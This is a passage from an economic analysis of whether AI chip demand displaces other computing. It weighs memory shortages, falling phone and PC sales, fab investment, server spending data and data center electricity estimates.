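Some of the fall in device sales has other causes. IDC mentions rising costs for components besides memory. PC sales in 2025 were also unusually high because of the upgrades TSMC described, so sales might have dipped in 2026 even with cheap memory.

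These explanations account better for why supply could not keep up than for why demand rose. If they are right, AI is one cause among several, but probably still the main one, because IDC names AI data centers as the main driver of the decline, and phone and PC sales fell as memory prices rose. The memory shortage is therefore strong evidence of displacement, since people are buying fewer phones and PCs than forecasters had recently expected.

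### Factories that AI demand pays for

The main argument against counting all of AI's memory as taken from other devices is that AI demand also finances factories. If AI companies had ordered less memory, the industry would have built less capacity. Some of today's AI chips therefore use capacity that would not otherwise exist, and factories under construction may eventually supply phones and PCs too.

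Investment has increased. SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm memory factories to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and another 11% in 2027, mainly because of AI. For all chip factories, SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects equipment spending of $159 billion in 2026 and $180 billion in 2027, and lists 150 factories or production lines that may begin volume production in 2026 or later.

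MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives TSMC's 2026 capital budget as $52 billion to $56 billion, mostly for advanced processes. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that capacity was about three times short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025).

The extra spending has produced little extra memory capacity so far. SEMI expects memory factories to have capacity for 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 and 4.2 million in 2027, growth of about 2%. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start a new line at Pyeongtaek, in South Korea, in 2028. IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and thinks new capacity will go to AI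 and other servers first. It forecasts 982 million phones in 2028, still 22% fewer than in 2025.

New processor factories are opening sooner. TSMC's 2 nm process provided 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes a plan to start mass production at five facilities within the first year, whereas a new process usually starts at one or two. However, TSMC introduces a new process every few years regardless of AI, and phone makers are usually among the first customers. AI can therefore explain some of the scale of the 2 nm expansion, but not the process itself.

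Governments also help pay for new factories. SEMI expects $374 billion of spending on 300 mm equipment between 2026 and 2028, including about $58 billion (16%) in Japan, Southeast Asia, Europe and the Middle East. It attributes much of the increase in those regions to government incentives meant to secure chip supplies.

Old forecasts provide a rough check on how much AI has enlarged the industry. In March 2023, when the AI boom had barely begun, SEMI forecast 300 mm capacity of 9.6 million wafers a month for 2026. Its later forecast of 7% annual growth implies about 9.7 million, so expected capacity rose by only about 1% over three years of AI demand.

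That 1% is still about 100,000 wafers a month, three times what the four AI chip designers used for logic in 2025, so it could cover their processors if all of it were suitable. But such a small difference between two forecasts can't establish that it does, and HBM also needs many wafers. The comparison does rule out a large AI-driven expansion of total wafer capacity by 2026. So far, AI has mostly changed which chips the factories make and how advanced those chips are.

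### The computing capacity that other users lost

The missing phones and PCs would have added little to the world's computing capacity compared with the AI chips. If 166 million phones each performed 11 trillion operations per second, like Apple's 2020 iPhones, they would provide less than 1 million H100-equivalents. PC shipments are about 41 million lower in 2026 than in 2025. If each of the missing PCs performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, like DeLong's desktop, they would provide about 2 million more H100-equivalents.

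If the stock of AI chips grew 2.6x in the year to September 2026, it added about 26 million H100-equivalents. The lost devices equal a little over a tenth of that, and probably less, because most of the missing phones are cheap models slower than an iPhone. The proportion would be higher in 32-bit arithmetic, where AI chips have a smaller advantage.

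## Data center evidence: new machines or a change in what is bought

Data center owners buy ordinary servers, which have only general-purpose processors, and accelerated servers, which also have AI chips. If their budgets had been fixed, spending on ordinary servers would have fallen as spending on accelerated servers rose. Something like this happened in 2023, but spending on both has grown since.

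### Server spending from 2020 to 2026

IDC (2025) reports that world spending on servers more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, to $235.7 billion, and that more than half of the 2024 total went on servers with GPUs. GPU servers could therefore account for most of the increase. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of IDC put 2025 spending at $444 billion. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) has since raised that figure to $454 billion and forecasts $685 billion to $702 billion for 2026.

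Spending on ordinary servers is total server spending minus spending on accelerated servers. The table uses figures from *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) and *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

| Spending in $ billion | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
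|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with GPUs | 55.2 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 87.4 |
| Servers with other accelerators | 8.0 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary servers | 30.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary servers' share | 33% | 30% | 29% | 31% |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, spending rose 37% on ordinary servers and 44% on accelerated servers. Seminara and Fernandez write that ordinary server revenue fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026, but their own figures imply that it rose 17%. They may have meant servers with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. Revenue from x86 servers fell 2.9%, but many of those servers also contain GPUs.

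Much of the increase came from higher prices. In the second quarter of 2026, suppliers shipped 16.7% more ordinary servers than a year earlier, and the average price rose 33.5%, to nearly $13,000. Stolarski and colleagues attribute the price rise mainly to memory. They also think some buyers ordered early to avoid further increases, so the 16.7% rise in shipments probably overstates the growth in underlying demand.

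In the first quarter of 2026, manufacturers had strong orders for ordinary servers but could not get enough memory, processors and hard drives to fill them. AI may therefore have limited sales of ordinary servers by making parts scarcer and more expensive, even though it did not take money budgeted for those servers.

### The fall of 2023

The best evidence that AI displaced ordinary servers comes from 2023. The research firm Gartner (2024) estimates that server spending rose 9.5% that year, to $140 billion, while shipments fell 14.5%. Its competitor Dell'Oro Group put the fall at 8%, according to Blocks and Files. One would expect spending to rise and shipments to fall if buyers gave up many cheap servers to pay for a few expensive ones.

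DIGITIMES's *Global server market, 2Q 2023* reports that some large cloud companies moved part of their budgets for ordinary servers to AI servers. Hsiao's *Global server market, 4Q 2023* reports that AI purchases also squeezed those budgets in the second half of 2023. Server shipments to Meta and Google each fell by more than 10% in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES.

But ordinary servers would probably have sold badly in 2023 anyway. Interest rates were high, and demand for cloud services had weakened after the pandemic. Customers had ordered too many servers in 2022 and were using up their inventories. Amazon was still absorbing the capacity it had added during the pandemic.

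The slump was also worst among customers who bought few AI servers. Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis found in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* that demand was weakest among telecom operators and companies running their own data centers. AI purchases cannot have used up much of these customers' budgets. AI may still have made them hesitate, since IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Shares, 2023* describes companies caught between decisions about AI and fears of a recession.

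Component sales put a rough upper limit on how much spending shifted from other components to accelerators. During 2023, Dell'Oro forecast that revenue from server and storage components would rise 11% that year but fall 27% without accelerators, according to Digitalisation World's *AI boosts the server semiconductor and component market*. Dell'Oro Group's *NVIDIA Led Server and Storage Component Revenues in 2023* later put the growth in accelerator revenue at 224%. These figures imply that spending on other components fell by about two-thirds as much as spending on accelerators rose. Even if every dollar lost by other components had gone to accelerators, a third of the increase would have been additional spending. The actual share was probably larger, because Dell'Oro attributes the fall to inventory adjustments.

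Owners were also keeping servers longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assume that the average life of a server rose from 5 years in 2020 to 5.7 years in 2023. To keep a constant number of servers, a company must replace 20% of them each year if they last 5 years, but only 17.5% if they last 5.7. The longer life would cut its purchases by 12%, similar to the drop in 2023 but spread over three years. Some companies may have kept old servers to save money for AI, but we cannot tell from the shipment data.

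The recovery in ordinary server sales suggests that budget shifts toward AI were not the main cause of the earlier fall. If they had been, sales should have kept falling as AI spending grew. But Hsiao expected large US cloud companies to begin a new round of ordinary server purchases in early 2024, and Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* describes a surge in demand for general-purpose servers. AI probably displaced ordinary servers at the largest cloud companies in 2023, but only for a while. It was probably a smaller cause of the overall fall than the slump after the pandemic.

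### Fewer purchases but more machines

US data suggest that the recovery was still incomplete in 2024. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) gives a figure of more than 6.5 million servers shipped to US customers in 2022. The Berkeley laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), gives 5.9 million for 2024, including more than 1.5 million with accelerators.

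That leaves about 4.4 million ordinary servers in 2024. The update's estimate of the installed stock implies that accelerated shipments averaged about 0.7 million a year from 2020 to 2023. If 2022 matched that average, ordinary shipments were about 5.8 million that year and fell by a quarter by 2024. The comparison is rough because the totals come from two editions of the data.

The number of ordinary servers in use, meaning those without accelerators, still grew by 8.6% a year between 2018 and 2024. US data centers had 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them ordinary, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 26.7 million were ordinary. Longer service lives could account for about half of that growth, since the assumed average rose from 4.4 to 5.7 years. Owners could therefore increase their stock of ordinary servers while buying fewer each year, though the average machine was older and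 slower than it would have been with faster replacement.

### Electricity by type of server

Electricity use lets us compare ordinary and accelerated servers without choosing a number format. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the electricity used by US servers with GPUs grew from less than 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, or about 1.65x a year. Ordinary servers' use grew from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh over the same period, or 1.12x a year.

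These estimates come from a model, not from electricity meters. The researchers add up several years of shipments to get the number of servers in use, multiply by the average power of each type, and add storage, networking and cooling. The average power depends on how busy the servers are, which few companies disclose. The 2024 edition assumed that AI servers answering users' requests ran at 40% of their maximum workload. After talking to industry experts, Smith and colleagues switched to a much lower figure, which reaches only 20% in 2030. If that figure and the power of idle AI servers were each 1.5 times as high, data centers would use about 20% more electricity in total in 2030.

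The update estimates that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030. AI servers would then use 84% of all server electricity. Ordinary servers would use the remaining 16%, about 68 TWh, which is slightly more than they used in 2023.

World estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that also bases its model on server shipments. In 2025, IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data center electricity use at 415 TWh for 2024. It projected that use would grow 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for ordinary servers until 2030. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts total use in 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17% from 2024, with use by AI-focused data centers up 50%.

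The IEA's forecasts allow an estimate of how much the remaining data centers grew. According to Enlit, the IEA expects AI-focused centers to triple their electricity use to 465 TWh by 2030, out of a total of 950 TWh for all data centers. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) gives a 40% increase for conventional centers. These figures imply that AI-focused centers used roughly 140 to 155 TWh in 2025 and the others used 6% to 8% more than in 2024. About 30% of that year's growth in data center electricity use therefore came from centers not built mainly for AI.

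### Gigawatts and operations per second

AI's power use has grown more slowly than its computing capacity because each generation of chips does more operations per watt. The IEA tracks large AI data centers by satellite and found that their power capacity had more than tripled in 18 months, or at least 2.1x a year. The next table compares this growth rate and the electricity estimates with the growth of AI chip stocks.

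| What the two rates cover | Power or electricity, growth per year | Operations per second, growth per year | Implied growth in operations per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated servers, 2017–2023; Nvidia's stock, 2019–2024 | 1.65 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Large AI data centers, 18 months to 2026; world stock, 2025 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| AI-focused data centers, 2025; world stock, 2025 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

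The first two rows fit Pilz and colleagues' finding that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34x a year. In log terms, 60% to 67% of the growth in AI capacity came from using more power, and the rest came from better chips.

The third row implies an implausibly fast gain in efficiency, probably because the IEA's category includes much more than recent AI chips. Shehabi and colleagues list a test in which a server with eight H100s averaged 7.8 kilowatts during training, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. The cumulative total of AI chips sold averaged about 13 million H100-equivalents over 2025. Even if all of them had run constantly and been no more efficient than H100s, they would have drawn about 15 gigawatts (GW) including cooling. The IEA figures imply an average of 16 to 18 GW, so AI-focused centers must also contain much other equipment, whose slower growth lowers the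 growth of the total.

The same test gives a rough figure for AI's power capacity. At 1 kilowatt each, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would need 20 GW before cooling. If B200s supplied all of that computing capacity, they would need about 11 GW, because a B200 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 and Nvidia rates it at 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The true figure is probably between the two.

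General-purpose computing capacity grew 1.61x a year between 1986 and 2007, and Koomey's long-run growth rate for computations per kilowatt-hour is 1.56x a year. If that rate applied to all installed computers, better energy efficiency supplied over 90% of the growth in capacity, compared with 33% to 40% of AI's growth.

AI's growth is more unusual in electricity use than in operations per second. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, growing about 15% a year. The power use of AI machines has grown about four to five times as fast in log terms, although from a much smaller base.

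### Data centers before the AI boom

Ordinary data centers expanded for most of the 2010s with almost no additional electricity. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020, in *Science*) challenged simpler analyses that had extrapolated energy use from growth in demand for data services. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarizes the results. World data center electricity use rose 6% from 2010 to 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances rose 6.5-fold. An instance is a virtual machine, a program that acts as a separate computer so that several customers can share one server.

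The 6.5-fold rise works out to 26% a year, while electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year. Over the same period, internet traffic rose more than tenfold and storage capacity rose 25-fold, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020).

Much of the saving came from using machines better. In the United States, companies moved work from their own server rooms to large shared data centers, which kept their servers busier and used less energy for cooling. Servers also used less power while idle.

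These figures help fill the gap in the record after 2007. Growth of 26% a year is far below the 61% for general-purpose computers in the earlier inventory, but close to the 21% to 26% that AI Impacts' totals imply for the years to 2023. The comparison is loose because instance counts measure work, not hardware capacity. Putting more instances on each server raises the count without adding capacity. But a typical instance may have been more powerful in 2018 than in 2010, which the count misses.

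US server shipments also suggest slow growth. They stayed between 2.8 and 3.4 million a year from the mid-2000s to 2016, so new capacity came mainly from better servers rather than more of them. Growth in ordinary data center computing had therefore slowed well before AI buyers could have crowded it out. A forecast based on the fast growth of 1986 to 2007 would wrongly count this slowdown as displacement and greatly exaggerate how much computing ordinary users have lost to AI.

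### Where the money came from

Total investment has grown too fast for AI spending to be only a shift from other purchases. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Dell'Oro Group reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft increased their data center investment by 76% in 2025, and that some of the additional money went to general-purpose servers and storage.

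If ordinary servers had the same share of server spending in the second half of 2025 as in the first, buyers spent about $140 billion on them that year, which equals Gartner's estimate for all servers in 2023. They spent roughly another $310 billion on accelerated servers. Without AI, buyers might have spent more on ordinary servers, but spending on them did not fall from its 2023 level.

Part of the new money comes from outside the technology companies. The IEA concludes that data center investment has become too large for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone, and that they will need large sums from capital markets. A cloud company that borrows to buy AI servers can leave its budget for ordinary servers unchanged, but its lenders have less to invest in other things, such as housing or factories. The AI servers would then displace investment elsewhere in the economy rather than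 other computing.

Borrowing also does not remove physical limits. Stolarski and colleagues report that power, cooling and building readiness increasingly limit AI installations. An owner with a fixed grid connection has to choose which servers to run on it, however much money is available. AI servers could therefore displace ordinary ones at such a site even while world spending on both is rising. National and world electricity totals would reveal this displacement only if it were common.

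### Work that moved to accelerators

AI compute can also grow because an existing task moves to a different kind of chip. If a company replaces 100 ordinary servers with five accelerated ones that do the same job, the count of AI chips rises even though the company is doing no new work.

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that the move to specialized chips is splitting computing between those chips and general-purpose processors. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialized chip soon lost its lead, which made its design costs hard to recover. Once that improvement slowed, specialized chips stayed ahead for longer, and users with large, repetitive calculations began to switch to them. As users switch, fewer customers remain to pay for the next general-purpose processor, so general-purpose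 processors improve more slowly and more users leave. Users whose work does not suit a specialized chip are left with these slowly improving processors.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Accelerator revenue first exceeded revenue from ordinary server processors in 2023, according to Dell'Oro Group. Smith and colleagues expect servers with four or more processors and no accelerators to fall from about 4% of US shipments in 2018 to less than 0.5% in 2030, because demanding work is moving to accelerated machines.

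Meta has probably moved some existing work to accelerators. It has used accelerators of its own design largely to rank posts and choose advertisements, tasks it long ran on ordinary servers. Market data in the Berkeley update suggest that several hundred thousand of these chips shipped in 2024, but Epoch AI's sales records exclude them, so they do not contribute to the 3.3x growth rate.

Work moved from ordinary servers to accelerators is unlikely to explain most of the growth in AI compute. If it did, ordinary servers should have become idle and owners should have bought fewer replacements for years, but the number of ordinary servers and their electricity use rose. Either new tasks filled the freed machines, or accelerators mostly do work that ordinary servers never did on a large scale, such as training large language models. The second explanation probably matters more, since ordinary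 processors would be impractically slow for that work.

The general-purpose market has not shrunk in the way Thompson and Spanuth's argument implies. Ordinary processors are still improving, mainly by adding cores, and some had 192 cores by 2025. A single-processor server can now do work that used to need two processors, so server counts understate the growth in capacity.

### AI agents and ordinary processors

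By 2026, AI was increasing demand for ordinary servers. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, runs its language model on accelerators but often uses ordinary processors to search databases, open websites or test code it has written. Smaller models can run on ordinary processors alone.

In late 2025, Lightwave's *AI drove data center capex up 59 percent in the third quarter* linked demand for general-purpose servers to cloud services and the growing use of trained models. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) made the same connection and predicted that total server shipments would grow 12.8%. If AI servers were about 15% of shipments, this forecast implies growth of about 10% in general-purpose servers. In October 2026, IDC raised its forecast for general-purpose servers because agents and other uses of trained models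 were adding demand for x86 machines.

This is evidence against the view that AI simply replaces ordinary computing, but it also weakens the evidence from server sales. If AI companies bought many of the additional ordinary servers in 2026, the 16.7% rise in shipments does not mean that other customers received 16.7% more. Those customers could even have received fewer, especially while memory was scarce. IDC classifies servers by their chips, not by the work they do, so its figures cannot show whether other customers received more servers or fewer.
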